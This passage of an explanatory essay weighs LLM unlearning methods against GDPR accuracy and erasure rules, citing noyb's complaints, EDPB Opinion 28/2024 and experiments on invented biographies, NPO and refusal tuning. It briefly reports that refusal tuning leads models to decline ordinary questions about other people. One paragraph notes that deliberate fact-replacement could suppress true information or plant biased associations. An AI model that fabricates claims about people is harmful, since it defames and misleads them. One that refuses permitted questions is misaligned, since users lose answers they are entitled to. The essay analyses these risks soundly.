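Training on invented biographies teaches a model to make false statements about a real person. Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. A company that answers an erasure request by teaching its model a false birthplace may satisfy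 Article 17 but breach Article 5.

No regulator appears to have ruled on that conflict, but two complaints by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, concern accidental falsehoods. The first, in April 2024, was about a wrong birthday that ChatGPT gave for the group's founder, according to IAPP's *GDPR complaint filed over alleged AI chatbot 'hallucination'* (2024). Silicon UK's *OpenAI Hit By Austrian Complaint Over ChatGPT ‘False Data’* reports that the group argued this broke the accuracy rule. The group also objected that people couldn't access the data ChatGPT processes about them. The Austrian authority decided the case was not its responsibility alone, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending around the end of 2025.

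The second complaint, Holmen's, was filed in Norway in March 2025. According to its case page, noyb wants the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI remove the defamatory output and train the model further so that it no longer gives inaccurate answers. The Irish commission has since taken the lead and was still handling the complaint in October 2026, according to Jansen in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. Training on invented biographies would be a poor way to meet noyb's demand, because it would replace one false account of a person's life with another, though less harmful, one.

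Jansen argues that whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen identified him by giving his full name and details that resembled his real life. By that test, true facts that survive in an invented biography do harm both by revealing something about the person and by making the false claims around them look real.

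In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities have to judge this case by case. A model that can write an accurate biography of a private person would have trouble meeting this standard, so a generated forget set could become evidence against the company. The Board also states that authorities may order the erasure of a model developed with unlawfully processed data, which gives companies a strong reason to want unlearning to work. The Board leaves open whether a false replacement counts as erasure.

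Enforcement offers little guidance so far. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

A model can generate false statements about people even when its unlearning method avoids invented biographies. NPO uses only factual biographies, but in Jin and colleagues' examples, the model's output after NPO named the actor Taylor Lautner, instead of Taylor Swift, as the person who had attended her school in Pennsylvania. It also gave Warren Buffett's nickname, the "Oracle of Omaha", to Warren G. Harding, an American president who died in 1923. Lautner hadn't asked anyone to change what the model generated about him. Still, there is an ethical difference between a company failing to prevent a falsehood and writing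 one into the training data.

*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* warns that people could also deliberately replace facts in a model to suppress true public information or plant biased associations. A politician, for example, might use an invented biography to hide a conviction.

### Why not have the model refuse?

A refusal makes no false claim about anyone. One of Liu and colleagues' criteria is therefore that an unlearned model should respond that it doesn't know. Refusal tuning can make a model decline questions about other people too. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* argues that developers can partly repair this by training the model on unrelated knowledge, but that a general tendency to fabricate is much harder to undo.

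The usual objection is that a refusal reveals that somebody removed something. How much it reveals depends on how well known the person is. Suppose one person in 1,000 has asked to be forgotten, and the model declines 95% of questions about them. Suppose it also declines 30% of questions about people as obscure as the woman with one Wikipedia article when they have made no request. A refusal raises the chance that she made a request from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. For people as famous as King, if the model declines perhaps one question in 1,000 when they have made no request, a refusal raises the chance to about 49%.

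The wording of a refusal can also suggest that the model is withholding something. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a model after refusal tuning responded to a question about the rapper 50 Cent with "I cannot provide an answer to that question". Liu and colleagues' model sounded as if it merely lacked information when it apologised for finding nothing on Benedetto Varchi and suggested that the name might be misspelled.

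Invented facts don't reliably hide the removal either. Anyone can look up Buffett's birth year and see that 1920 is wrong, so the false answer draws attention much as a refusal would. An invented fact hides the removal only when the reader can't check it, which is more likely with a private person. Private people also have the least public record to set against a false claim.
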